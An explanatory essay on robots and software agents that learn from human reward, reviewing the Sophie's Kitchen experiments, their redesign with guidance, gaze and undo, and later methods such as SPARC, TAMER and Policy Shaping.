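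A warning can do similar damage. Suppose Sophie has put the bowl on the table and sensibly turned back to the shelf to fetch the flour. The player is afraid that Sophie will take the tray too early, so the player clicks on the tray and sends −0.8. The algorithm gives turning back to the shelf a Q-value of 0.3 × (−0.84), or about −0.25, and Sophie becomes less likely to go back for ingredients.

Guidance does less harm when the action just finished was a step towards what the player wants. If Sophie turns to the shelf and the player rewards the flour, the credit goes to turning to the shelf, which Sophie must do before picking up the flour. A player who gives guidance only after a useful step may therefore teach Sophie quite well by accident.

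Sophie could also seem to obey by chance. It has seven possible actions at the start of a trial, so even when choosing at random it picks up the bowl one time in seven. A player who had just clicked on the bowl could easily take this as a response. If the player then praised Sophie for picking up the bowl, the algorithm would this time credit the right action.

These effects may explain how 17 of the 18 players taught Sophie the recipe even though so many of their rewards missed the intended action. Those rewards probably made training longer instead. MIT Media Lab states on its project page that players' strategies greatly influenced training time. The conference paper does not compare training times between players who gave a lot of guidance and players who gave little, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from misread rewards.

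### Were these rewards really guidance?

A player might have meant the reward as feedback and sent it too late. For example, if Sophie picks up the bowl and a player wants to praise that action, Sophie may put the bowl back before the player can move the mouse to it. The praise then goes to an empty bowl on the shelf, and the researchers count it as guidance. Under the published rules, Sophie has seven options after picking up the bowl at the start. It can turn left or right, put the bowl down, or try to use it on any of the other four objects. When Sophie chooses at random, it puts the bowl straight back about one time in seven.

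A player might also have been praising Sophie for putting the tray back on the shelf, since the recipe doesn't need it until the batter is ready. The researchers excluded the flour, eggs and spoon for much the same reason, but it also applies to the tray.

Mistakes and exceptions like these could explain why a player sent one or two such rewards, but they poorly explain why others sent many. The 15 out of 18 includes both kinds of player, so it is better read as the number who may have tried guidance at least once. The group was also so small that, even if it had been a random sample of the public, 15 out of 18 would be compatible with a true share from about 59% to 96%.

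The first measure has a weakness too. When Sophie uses the flour on the bowl, she uses two objects, and the published descriptions don't make clear which one counts as the last object used. If it was the flour, a player who rewarded the bowl because it now had flour in it would have been giving ordinary feedback, but the analysis would have counted the reward as a mismatch.

The researchers had the data for a stricter test, which would have counted only rewards for objects that Sophie had not touched since the kitchen last reset. Such a reward can't be late praise for something she did with the object. A player could still have clicked on the wrong thing by mistake, but this would be rare enough to distinguish from a habit.

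The interviews make up for some of this, since players said their purpose was guidance. But the accounts of the interviews differ. In the early write-up, Thomaz and Breazeal report what players answered "when asked about their use of the object specific rewards". In the thesis, Thomaz describes the interviews as unprompted, with players invited to share their thoughts. The players' answers are stronger evidence if they brought up guidance on their own than if an experimenter asked them what the object rewards were for.

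Players had also just completed the questionnaire, which included the statement "The robot character understood where I was trying to direct it." This wording might have encouraged them to say they had been directing the robot. It can't have affected the logged rewards, because players had already sent them.

### Did the game invite guidance?

The game may have encouraged players to give guidance, partly because the instructions did not tie object rewards to past actions. Thomaz also told players that Sophie "may need your help baking the cake more than once", and a person asked to help someone bake will probably point to the next ingredient. Objects lit up when the mouse passed over them, and clicking on one was the player's only way to direct Sophie's attention.

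Someone with only a good button and a bad button would have found it harder, though not impossible, to express "use the bowl next". The cleaning robot's owner gave this kind of guidance by pressing +1 to mean "yes, go in there". Players could also guide Sophie by sending a general reward just before an action they wanted. But a general reward looks the same in the log whether the player meant it as guidance or feedback, so the researchers could measure guidance only where players had clicked on an object.

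The study therefore can't show what share of all human reward is guidance. Players varied greatly in how often they used object rewards, and many had stopped using them by the end. Those players may have stopped trying to guide Sophie, or they may have kept guiding her with general rewards. The same problem arises in applying the result to Cobot, whose users could only reward or punish it and couldn't attach a reward to a roll call it had not yet started.

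A follow-up by Thomaz and colleagues provides better evidence that people want to guide a learner. The team gave players a separate signal for guidance, and players used it more when the robot's gaze showed that it was unsure what to do. This fits the interviews, although these players had a guidance button and instructions for using it, whereas the earlier players had only reward.

Players who misread the instructions still meant these rewards as guidance, and the rewards misled the algorithm just as much.

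### More praise than punishment

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players sent more positive rewards than negative ones even in the first quarter of each session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This suggests the imbalance didn't arise only because Sophie improved and gave players more to praise, which was Thomaz and colleagues' first explanation. Researchers call this tendency a *positive bias*.

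Standard reinforcement learning treats a reward of +0.5 and a punishment of −0.5 as equal and opposite. If people praise more readily than they punish, the two are not equally informative. A rare punishment may mean much more than praise, which may mean only that the player saw nothing badly wrong.

A majority of positive rewards does not by itself show that players were judging Sophie too kindly. One reason is that guidance is probably more often positive than negative. A player who wants Sophie to use the bowl next can reward the bowl, whereas with negative rewards she would have to rule out the spoon, the tray, the flour and the eggs in turn. Suppose a player sends 100 rewards, of which 30 are positive guidance and 70 are feedback split evenly between praise and punishment. Her rewards are then 65% positive, even though she judges Sophie's actions without bias. The published figures do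 not separate guidance from feedback.

The game also automatically sent negative rewards for disasters and positive ones for finished cakes. Players were told this in the instructions, so they had little reason to punish the worst mistakes themselves. Finished cakes must have been rare in the first quarter, so these automatic rewards probably removed more occasions for punishment than for praise.

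Five of Sophie's seven options at the start of a trial are also useful, because they pick up something the recipe needs. Many different orders of actions lead to a cake, so a relaxed but fair teacher could approve of most of these options. To show that players were too generous, the researchers would have had to compare each reward with whether the action brought Sophie closer to the goal. They could have done this for feedback, since they had the logs and knew the recipe, but they report only how many rewards were positive.

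The count also leaves out the size of each reward. Sophie's players could choose any value between −1 and 1, so a player who sent 70 rewards of +0.3 and 30 of −0.9 would be positive 70% of the time, but her rewards would add up to −6. The average sizes of the positive and negative rewards would have shown whether players punished less often but more severely.

Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may also have stopped sending negative rewards because Sophie carried on regardless. Carrying on looks like the right response to praise, but after punishment it looks as if the robot has ignored the player, since a person would stop or put the object down.

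In her thesis, Thomaz adds that praise tells a learner only that what it did was good, while punishment tells it both that its last action was bad and that it is now in a bad situation it should correct. Negative reward would then be partly guidance, even when the player does not click on anything in particular. Thomaz presents this as an intuition. The first study has no direct evidence for it, but it is consistent with the complaint that Sophie did not react.

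### Reward as encouragement

The other explanation for the positive bias is that players were encouraging Sophie. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have taught in the way that came naturally, treating the robot as a social being that needed motivation. Some might have felt bad about sending negative rewards. In the interviews, some players said they believed Sophie would learn better from positive feedback.

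A player could hold this last belief, that praise teaches better, without wanting to encourage the robot, much as a dog trainer might prefer treats to scolding because treats work. The comments therefore show that some players favoured praise deliberately, but not that they were trying to encourage Sophie. In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal conclude only that people "may" also use reward to motivate.

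The distinction affects learning because players often encourage the learner when it is doing badly. If Sophie picks up the tray too early and the player sends +0.3 to cheer it up, the Q-value of picking up the tray rises from 0 to 0.3 × 0.26, or 0.078, so Sophie becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. A child would understand that the player was offering encouragement, not approving of the action.

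The researchers planned to test the idea by letting players send encouragement ("Doing good Sophie!") separately from feedback ("That was good!"). MacQuarrie (2012), a student summarizing the 2008 journal article, describes a version of the game that appears to follow this plan, in which players could reward the robot itself. She reports that this evened out the positive and negative rewards.

If so, some of the surplus praise in the first study was probably meant for Sophie in general, and players moved it to the new channel when they had one. This is the best evidence that players used reward as encouragement, but it comes second-hand from MacQuarrie, who gives no figures. Her summary also supports the other explanation, since players felt that the robot ignored their punishments less when it could undo a bad action. Both causes could easily have contributed in the original game.

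Sophie's appearance may also have mattered. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports a user study in which people critiqued a robot's movements while it performed a task. The researchers expected people to be more lenient with a robot they found cute, and their results suggest that the balance of positive and negative feedback shifts with perceived cuteness. They also warn that too much positive feedback can stop a robot from reaching the best behaviour. Sophie was a named, cartoon-like character, and nobody has run the original game with a plain grey box instead, so it isn't clear how much of the 69.8% came from the character.

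### How players adapted to Sophie

Players sent more rewards per action over the first three quarters of the session. Thomaz and colleagues had expected a decline, because Cobot's users had sent fewer rewards over time. The average over the whole session was 0.77 rewards per action, with a standard deviation of 0.18, but by the third quarter many players were sending about one reward per action or more. Only the latest reward counted, so any beyond one per action were wasted.

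The researchers explain the rise as a change in players' mental model of the robot, their idea of how it works. Several players said they had realised at some point that their rewards were helping Sophie learn, even though it showed no immediate reaction, and had then sent more. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, with large improvements all at once. This fairly describes how Q-learning looks from outside, because the effect of a reward usually became visible only after the kitchen reset.

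Another possibility is that players kept the same habits while Sophie's actions improved. Suppose a player rewards 90% of good actions and punishes 50% of bad ones. When 40% of Sophie's actions are good, the player sends 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.66 signals per action, counting both rewards and punishments. When 80% are good, the player sends 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.82. The ratio rises although the player has learned nothing about Sophie. Players may also have become quicker with the mouse. The interviews favour the researchers' explanation, but the team could have separated these causes by using the logs to calculate how often players responded to good and bad actions in each quarter.

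Players' use of object rewards is clearer evidence that they adapted. Many tried object rewards in the first quarter and had stopped by the last, and several told the experimenter that these rewards did not seem to work. They were right, and must have worked this out from Sophie's behaviour.

This adaptation did not always help Sophie. Q-learning benefits most from rewards given early, when the agent is choosing almost at random and a little direction can prevent many wasted trials. Players gave fewer rewards at that stage because they did not yet know that rewards worked. By the time they were responding to nearly every action, Sophie often needed the help less.

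The contrast with Cobot is smaller than it looks, because Sophie's players were paid volunteers who had little time to get bored and could see the robot improve within half an hour.

The results also don't rule out the decline in rewards that Isbell and colleagues attributed to satisfaction, because the graphs of rewards per action cover only the first three quarters of the session. A player whose robot had nearly mastered the recipe in the last quarter might have sat back and watched, as User M may have done once Cobot was producing enough roll calls.

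## Did the robot learn better once it was redesigned around its teachers?

After the first study, Thomaz and Breazeal changed Sophie in three ways. They gave players a separate signal for pointing at what Sophie should use next, made Sophie look at the objects it might use before it acted, and made it reverse an action that a player had strongly punished.

The guidance signal and the reversals both reduced the number of failed attempts. Sophie's gaze toward objects changed the timing of players' guidance, but the published comparison does not cover whether it made Sophie learn faster.

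### A separate signal for guidance

In the new version, players sent reward as before, but they could no longer attach it to an object. Clicking an object with the right button drew a yellow square around it, and the instructions described this as a way to direct Sophie's attention. Sophie then went through these steps for every action:

1. It waited 1.5 seconds for guidance.
2. If the player had marked an object, it chose at random among the actions that involved that object. Otherwise it chose as before.
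3. It acted, paused for a reward and updated the Q-value of the action in the usual way.

Guidance therefore affected which action Sophie took but did not directly change any Q-value. If the player marks the bowl at the start of a trial, Sophie picks it up, because that is the only one of the seven possible actions that involves the bowl. If the player then sends +0.8, the Q-value of picking up the bowl rises from 0 to 0.228. In the original game, a player could reward the bowl twice and teach Sophie only to put the spoon back.

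The player still had to send the reward. If she marked the bowl and then did nothing, the Q-value of picking it up would fall to −0.012, and Sophie could learn that step only from credit passed back from later steps. Guidance also didn't cover turning, which involves no object, so a player couldn't use the yellow square to send Sophie to the table.

### Practised and novice trainers

Thomaz first acted as the trainer herself to find out the most that guidance could help. She trained ten agents with reward alone, responding to every action, and ten more with the same rewards plus guidance at every opportunity. To save effort, she shortened the recipe, for example by leaving out the stirring.

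She then compared novices who had both signals with novices who had only reward. Neither comparison used simulated trainers.

| Measure | Thomaz, reward only → with guidance | Novices, reward only → with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Trials needed | 6.4 → 4.5 (30% fewer) | 28.5 → 14.6 (49% fewer) |
| Actions needed | 152 → 93 (39% fewer) | 816 → 368 (55% fewer) |
| Failed trials | 48% fewer | 38% fewer |
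| Failures before the first success | 4.2 → 2.3 (45% fewer) | 41% fewer |
| Different states visited | 44 → 26 (40% fewer) | 124 → 63 (50% fewer) |

Thomaz reports these differences as statistically significant, so chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large. Her own sessions show only that guidance can help a trainer who knows the algorithm and gives guidance consistently. The novices' sessions are better evidence that guidance helps ordinary people. The two columns can't show whether she or the novices gained more, because she used the shortened recipe.

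Guidance also kept Sophie closer to sensible ways of baking the cake. Thomaz listed the states on every route to the goal that repeated no state and was at most 25% longer than the shortest route. Sophie spent 72.4% of its time in these states with guidance and 60.3% without.

The size of the gain in the novice study is uncertain because the two groups may have differed in more than the game they played. Thomaz describes recruiting "additional people" for the guidance game and comparing them with "a second group" who had only reward. If she did not assign people to the groups at random, one group may, for example, have known more about machine learning.

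The measures also count trials and actions, not minutes, and the guidance version waited 1.5 seconds before each action. Suppose an action otherwise takes two seconds and the version without guidance has no such wait. The 816 actions without guidance would last 27 minutes and the 368 with guidance about 21 minutes, so 55% fewer actions would save only about 21% of the player's time. Reducing the number of actions matters more for a physical robot, which can wear out or break things.

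### Looking before acting

The next change was meant to show players when Sophie needed guidance. Before acting, Sophie found the actions whose Q-values were within a small bound of the highest and looked for one second at the object involved in each. It then acted, following any guidance the player had sent. Sophie therefore looked around for longer when more actions had similar Q-values, and for a second at most once it had learned to value one action clearly above the rest.

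At the start of the online game, Sophie could turn left or right, or pick up the flour, the eggs or the tray. With all the Q-values at 0, it would look at the three objects one after another. It would give no sign that it might turn instead, since turning involves no object.

More than 75 people played online. All of them could send both reward and guidance, and for some of them Sophie also looked at objects. Thomaz then checked how many actions Sophie was choosing between when players sent guidance. Players who saw Sophie look at objects sent 48% of their guidance when she had three or more choices, compared with 36% for the other players. They sent 79% of it when she had three or fewer choices, compared with 85% for the others.

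These groups overlap because both include the moments when Sophie had exactly three choices. Subtracting the share of guidance sent at three or more choices from 100% gives the share sent at one or two, which was 64% when Sophie did not look at objects and 52% when it did. Looking at objects moved some guidance to the moments when Sophie was less certain, but players still sent about half of it when Sophie had nearly made its choice.

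The statistical evidence is modest. Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and found probabilities of 0.015 and 0.027 that chance would produce differences at least this large. Counting differences in both directions doubles these to about 0.03 and 0.054, which puts the second just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

The change in waiting time may also explain the result. When Sophie didn't look at objects to show what it was considering, it always waited 1.5 seconds. When it did, it waited three seconds if it was choosing between three objects and one second if it had settled on one. Even a player who ignored where Sophie looked would probably have sent a larger share of guidance when Sophie was uncertain, because there was more time to send it. Thomaz could have separated the two effects by running a version in which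 Sophie paused for the same length of time while staring straight ahead.

Sophie also did not always need the most help when it had the most choices. If a player's mistaken reward has left Sophie with a clear preference for turning away from the shelf without taking the flour, guidance towards the flour would be very useful. But the study counts such guidance as sent when Sophie's uncertainty was low, so a well-timed correction makes the player's timing look worse.

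### Undoing a punished action

The third change gave Sophie a visible response to punishment. If the last reward was below −0.25, Sophie next tried to undo its last action. It turned back, put down what it had picked up, or picked up what it had put down. It could not undo using one object on another, such as adding flour to the bowl, because it had no way to take the flour back out. The punishment still lowered the Q-value.

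Suppose Sophie is holding the eggs and turns to face the empty oven. The player sends −0.8, which lowers the Q-value of that turn to about −0.25. The original Sophie can then turn left, turn right or put the eggs in the oven, which ends the trial in disaster. If it chooses at random, it fails one time in three. The new Sophie turns back at once.

Thomaz tested this online with 97 people who could send reward but not guidance.

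| Measure | Original | With undo | Change | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed trials | 6.94 | 4.37 | −37% | below 0.001 |
| Failures before the first cake | 6.40 | 3.87 | −40% | below 0.001 |
| Actions before the first cake | 209 | 165 | −21% | 0.01 |
| Total actions | 256 | 224 | −12% | 0.095 |

The drop in failures is the clearest result. Sophie also visited significantly fewer different states. The difference in total actions was not statistically significant, partly because the number needed varied so much between players.

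Undoing helped mainly before Sophie finished its first cake. After that, Sophie failed about 0.5 times on average in both versions (the first row minus the second). The version with undo then took about 59 further actions before players stopped training, compared with 47 for the original. These averages don't show why. Players may have wanted to see Sophie succeed more often, or Sophie may have had more left to learn because it had seen fewer states.

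The undo rule could also go wrong, because Sophie reversed whatever action the punishment followed. If an annoyed player punished Sophie twice, the second punishment could arrive after Sophie had turned away from the oven, and Sophie would turn back towards it. A warning about the next action could also make Sophie undo a sensible one, such as turning to the shelf. The results show that such cases did not outweigh the benefit on average.

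### Changes tested one at a time

Thomaz added guidance to a game with only reward, added Sophie's gaze to a game with guidance, and tested undo in a game without guidance. She did not report a test of all three changes together. The separate gains can't simply be added up, because undo can't prevent a failure that guidance has already prevented.

Guidance and undo might also help each other. Suppose Sophie has picked up the spoon, but the player wants Sophie to take the bowl, which is empty on the shelf. If the player marks the bowl, the only action that involves it is using the spoon on it, which would probably achieve nothing. If the player first punishes Sophie for taking the spoon, undo makes Sophie put it down, and the player can then guide Sophie to the bowl. With guidance alone, the player could only mark the spoon and hope that Sophie put it down.

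Thomaz and Breazeal planned a separate signal for encouragement, but in the version they described in 2005, it did not yet change how Sophie learned. The algorithm still treated encouragement as ordinary reward, so encouraging Sophie after a mistake would have reinforced the mistake.

### Leonardo

The MIT team also tried these ideas on its physical robot, Leonardo. Thomaz asked people to teach it the names of three buttons and then have it switch them all on. With half of the people, Leonardo looked where they pointed, nodded, and shrugged when confused. With the others, it looked straight ahead except when it was about to press or point to a button, and it nodded or shook its head only to answer a direct question.

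Thomaz analysed data from 18 of the 21 participants, nine in each group. Sessions averaged 105 seconds with the expressive robot and 176 seconds with the other, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.082). Among sessions with at least two errors, the averages were 112 and 293 seconds, and the difference was highly significant. But the published averages imply that this comparison involved only six people in one group and four in the other. In sessions with fewer errors, the expressive robot was slightly slower.

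The clearest benefit was that people could see whether Leonardo had understood them. They asked it to point to a button 1.4 times on average, compared with 6.9 times for the less expressive robot. If Leonardo looked at the red button when someone was trying to name the blue one, the person could quickly name the red one instead. This supports the idea behind Sophie's gaze, but these people taught with speech and pointing, not reward.

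In another project, *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration*, Thomaz and Breazeal let Leonardo explore toy boxes by itself. It had two internal drives, one that rose when something unfamiliar happened and one that tracked how reliably it could do what it had learned. These affected whether it explored, practised or started learning a new task. A person could suggest an action, but this only made Leonardo more likely to explore, so it might still practise something else. The designers wanted it to use a teacher's help without depending on it.

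### A test against direct control

A decade later, Senft, Baxter and colleagues rebuilt Sophie's Kitchen in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) to test whether people should guide a robot through rewards at all. One version of their robot followed Thomaz and Breazeal's design, with reward, guidance, looking and undo. The other used a method they call SPARC, which gave the teacher control over every action.

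The SPARC robot looked at the object or place its next action involved, then waited two seconds. If the teacher did nothing, the robot took the action and recorded a reward of 0.25 for it. If the teacher clicked on something else, the robot took the corresponding action and recorded 0.5 for it. Teachers could choose any action, including turning, and never had to send a reward themselves.

Forty people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, used both versions. Half started with each. They trained the robot in three separate sessions, for up to 25 minutes each, and then did the same with the other version. After every session the robot worked alone once, and the researchers counted how many of six steps it completed, from putting the bowl on the table to putting the tray in the oven. An earlier paper by the same team, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, in *SPARC*, gives the medians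 for the first session:

| Measure | Reward and guidance | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed alone, out of 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Teaching time | 16.3 minutes | 9.0 minutes |
| Failures during teaching | 9 | 3 |
| Messages sent by the teacher | 248 | 141 |

In every session, the robot completed more steps and failed less often with SPARC, whichever version people used first. The saving in messages was less reliable, and was significant in only two of the six sessions after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Practice shortened the teaching but did not significantly improve the robot's performance with either version.

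Only five of the 40 participants (12.5%) taught the whole recipe with reward and guidance. Senft and colleagues count 79 successes with SPARC. If each was one session, people succeeded in about two thirds of the 120 SPARC sessions, so even with direct control they often failed to teach the robot to bake the cake alone.

People also found SPARC less demanding, and 38 of the 40 preferred it. About half of all participants said the reason for their preference was control or being able to tell the robot what to do. Ten thought the version with reward was more natural, some because the robot seemed to think for itself or learn from its mistakes.

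One of the researchers also trained each version five times using the best strategy available. Both versions learned the recipe every time. The reward version took 4.5 minutes and failed 3.2 times on average, while SPARC took 0.6 minutes and never failed. Even a trainer who made no mistakes could not always stop the reward version from doing something harmful before it had learned not to.

### Why did so few people succeed with reward?

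In Thomaz's first study, 17 of 18 players taught Sophie the recipe with reward alone. Surprisingly few succeeded ten years later with a version that was supposed to be easier to teach.

Senft and colleagues suggest that Thomaz's players knew more about machine learning than their own participants did. Thomaz's players rated their familiarity a little under halfway up the scale, while the later participants rated theirs at 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, a fifth of the way up. Senft and colleagues also found that people did not consistently reward correct actions. This fits Thomaz's study, in which players used reward for several purposes besides judging the last action.

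But the new robot also learned differently. The team did not have Thomaz's code and rebuilt the game from the published descriptions. Ordinary Q-learning updates an action's value using the value of the best action in the *next* state. The new robot's rule used the best action in the *current* state instead, so credit did not pass back from later steps to earlier ones.

Under the new rule, the cleaning robot's Q-value for going to the study would have stayed at 0, because nothing in the hall had any value. Someone would have had to reward that step directly to raise it.

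The new robot also always took the action with the highest Q-value, whereas Thomaz's sometimes tried others. If a player rewarded the new robot once for turning from the shelf to the table and once for turning back, while the objects stayed in place, it could turn back and forth until someone intervened. The researchers saw robots get stuck in loops, and players often kept trying the same thing to break the loop.

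Both versions used the same learning rule, but it probably hurt the reward version more. SPARC rewarded every action that the teacher chose or allowed, so no step in the recipe went unrewarded. In the reward version, if a player forgot to reward a step, the reward for finishing the cake could not make up for it. Senft and colleagues say that ordinary Q-learning would have performed better, and using it would have made the experiment a fairer test of Thomaz and Breazeal's design.

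The study is therefore good evidence that SPARC was easier for novices than this particular reward robot. It doesn't show that Thomaz's redesign failed. It also doesn't show which of the three changes helped or hurt, because the reward version always included all three.

### When control can replace reward

SPARC's large advantage suggests that people who know the next step should be able to tell the robot what it is. Senft and colleagues cite earlier research that recommends teaching a new task by demonstration and using feedback later to refine it.

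SPARC still learned from reward, but the software set the reward values. This avoided misplaced praise, but the robot treated silence as approval. Suppose it used Thomaz's learning rate of 0.3 and discount factor of 0.75. If a distracted teacher lets a wrong action through once, its Q-value rises from 0 to 0.075, and the robot will suggest it again next time. If the teacher then corrects it, the right action gets a value of 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.75 × 0.075), or about 0.17, and the robot will prefer it. After three lapses, however, the wrong action would have a value of about 0.21, and one correction would not be enough to change the robot's preference.

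Direct control also requires the teacher to know what the robot should do at each moment. Participants knew this because they were given written instructions for baking the cake. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a robot under direct control could just replay the teacher's actions. They argue that learning still helped, because the robot could drop unnecessary loops from what the teacher had shown it and continue from any state it had visited in training.

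For other tasks, judging a result is easier than specifying the steps. Thomaz gives the example of teaching someone to ride a bicycle, where general feedback is easier to give than exact instructions about how to move. Similarly, Cobot's users could tell whether they had enjoyed a remark, but choosing every remark for Cobot would have defeated the purpose of having it.

A trainer can also use reward to stop a mistake before it happens. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a robot named Nexi that learned from people's reactions both to what it had done and to what it was about to do. If the robot was about to do something dangerous, the trainer could punish the intention, and the robot could learn to avoid the action without ever taking it.

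## What does a person's reward tell a learning agent?

Isbell's and Thomaz's teams both started with an algorithm that tries to collect as much human reward as possible. People often gave reward in ways that made little sense for training such an algorithm. Sophie's players rewarded objects the robot had not touched and praised it while it was still failing, and Cobot's most enthusiastic trainers largely stopped giving reward. Between 2009 and 2019, other researchers proposed four different ways for an agent to interpret a +1 from a person.

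### Reward to add up

If an agent adds up its rewards, a person who praises each good step can accidentally reward it for going in circles. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot gives it +1 for going from the hall to the study, which is a step towards the charger, and −0.5 for going back to the hall. Each round trip earns the robot 0.5. Plugging itself in earns one more reward and ends the trial, so a robot that maximizes its long-run total will keep going back and forth instead. Researchers call this a *positive reward cycle*, or reward loop.

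Whether the robot circles forever depends on its discount factor, γ. Suppose the owner also sends +1 when the robot plugs itself in. With γ at 0.9, a robot in the hall gets a discounted return of (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²), or about 2.9, from circling forever. Going straight to the charger returns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the robot circles. With Thomaz's γ of 0.75, the loop returns about 1.4 and the charger 1.75, so the robot plugs itself in.

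But if the owner doesn't punish the steps back, the loop is worth about 2.3 even at 0.75, and the robot circles again. People who praise more readily than they punish are therefore more likely to create loops. Sophie was partly protected because it could not undo many of the steps in the recipe, such as adding flour to the bowl. It could still turn back and forth, or pick up the spoon and put it down again, for as long as someone praised it. Cobot was less prone to loops because its remarks were not steps towards a goal.

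### A judgement to predict

The robot gets no reward from the charger until it plugs itself in, so the algorithm has to work out which earlier steps helped. A person can see where a step leads, so when the owner praises the robot for entering the study, she has already taken into account that the charger is there.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a method called TAMER on this idea. A TAMER agent learns to predict the reward its trainer would give for each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. In the simplest case, it updates its prediction like this:

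new prediction = old prediction + step size × (reward − old prediction)

The formula has no term for the value of the next state, so the agent never adds up future rewards. In the cleaning robot example, the predictions in the study settle at 1 for plugging in and −0.5 for going back, so the robot plugs itself in instead of repeating the loop.

TAMER also makes no update when the trainer sends nothing. Knox and Stone reasoned that a silent trainer might not be paying attention, or might have stopped because she was satisfied. For agents that act several times a second, TAMER divides each reward among recent actions according to how likely the trainer was to be reacting to each one.

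Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two computer tasks. In the first, nine people trained agents to play Tetris, in which the player clears lines by fitting falling blocks together. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines a game, while the conventional learning programs that Knox and Stone list had cleared at most five. The best of those programs eventually cleared more than 500,000 lines a game, but it needed 3,000 games to get there. In the second task, 19 people trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. Their agents did better than a well-tuned conventional program for about five attempts, and then the program caught up.

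Most of the Tetris trainers stopped sending rewards by the end of the fifth game, saying that they did not think they could train the agent to play any better. They did not stop out of boredom or complete satisfaction. Because TAMER ignores the absence of reward, the agents kept what they had learned.

TAMER has trouble when a trainer keeps giving rewards but makes them smaller. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues used TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They gave many quick rewards for staying, which added up to a large signal. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed. They then rewarded it once for staying, a smaller signal than before, and it drove forward.

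Suppose the robot predicted a reward of 4 for staying and 3 for driving forward. The trainer then gives a single reward of 1 to show approval of staying. With a step size of 0.5, this lowers the robot's prediction for staying to 2.5, so it now predicts more reward for driving forward.

Knox and Stone knew that trainers' standards might change. They call a person's reward a "moving target" and cite the Cobot work as some evidence, so they chose a learning method that could follow changes. But following the change causes the problem here, because the trainer's rewards shrank even though her wishes stayed the same.

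### Evidence about the right action

Isbell and Thomaz later worked together at Georgia Tech and co-wrote *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013). *Policy Shaping* treats each human reward as a "right" or "wrong" label, rather than an amount, from a trainer who is usually but not always correct.

Suppose a trainer labels actions correctly 80% of the time, so her consistency, C, is 0.8. She praises the same action twice. If the action is right, the chance of two praises is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it is wrong, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. An agent that had no opinion beforehand should therefore believe that the action is right with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. One praise and one punishment cancel out, so only the difference between the two counts matters:

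P(right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

Here d is the number of positive signals minus the number of negative ones. With no signals the probability is 0.5, and with one positive signal it is 0.8. If C is 0.5, the trainer is guessing, and the probability stays at 0.5 whatever signals she sends.

The agent also learns from the environment, and it multiplies the probabilities from that learning by those from the person's feedback. If its own experience gives one of two actions a probability of 0.3 and being praised once gives that action 0.8, the products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for that action and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the other. The agent chooses the praised action 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 63% of the time.

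The formula would have suited Cobot's hugs. The team counted a hug as a fraction of an explicit reward, and a designer could instead give hugs a lower C. If C were 0.6, two hugs would imply a probability of 0.69 that a remark was right. But the formula assumes that each signal is an independent judgement, so typing "reward" three times after one roll call would need special treatment.

Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher to control how often it responded and how often it was wrong. They compared it with three earlier methods, including one that simply added human reward to the game's own points. Their method did best in six of eight tests. In Frogger, with a teacher that responded to every action and was always right, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.11 for adding the rewards together. A score of 0 means the agent did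 no better than it would have without a teacher. Adding the rewards together also produced loops when feedback was rare or unreliable, and the Pac-Man agent sometimes moved back and forth between two squares until a ghost approached.

When the teacher responded to only one action in ten, none of the methods helped much, and the new method scored −0.01 and 0.02. Cobot's users responded even less often, to one action in twenty. The agent also started with a good estimate of C, the teacher's reliability, which a real agent would have to work out for each person.

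The more serious limitation is that the simulated teacher's mistakes were random. A Sophie player who rewarded the empty bowl to suggest using it next made the same "mistake" every time. In the earlier example, she sent two rewards for the bowl just after Sophie had put the spoon back. If the agent credits these to its last action, the formula gives a 94% probability that putting the spoon back was right.

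### A comparison with current behaviour

Under all three accounts so far, a trainer would give the same reward for an action however the agent usually behaved. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with people recruited online, who trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow tile quickly without crossing the green ones. The researchers told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two rounds the dog behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green tiles but wasn't the shortest.

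People rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. On average, they praised the same step if it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punished it if it didn't. The first step of the third round got an average rating of 9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people's rewards resemble the *advantage* of an action, which measures how much better it is than what the agent would normally do:

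A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the Q-values in state s, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the others 0. If the agent takes the good action 10% of the time, that action's advantage is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Once the agent takes it 99% of the time, the advantage is 0.01. A trainer who rewards according to advantage will stop praising behaviour that has become routine.

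The dog experiment only partly fits this. If people had rated pure advantage, the step would have scored about 0 when the dog had always been alright, and lowest when the dog had been good. But it scored well below 0 in the first case, and the scores in the two cases didn't differ significantly. People seem to have compared the dog with the behaviour they wanted as well as with its past behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends the method to neural networks, describes feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour against the trainer's desired policy. That description fits the negative scores better than pure advantage does.

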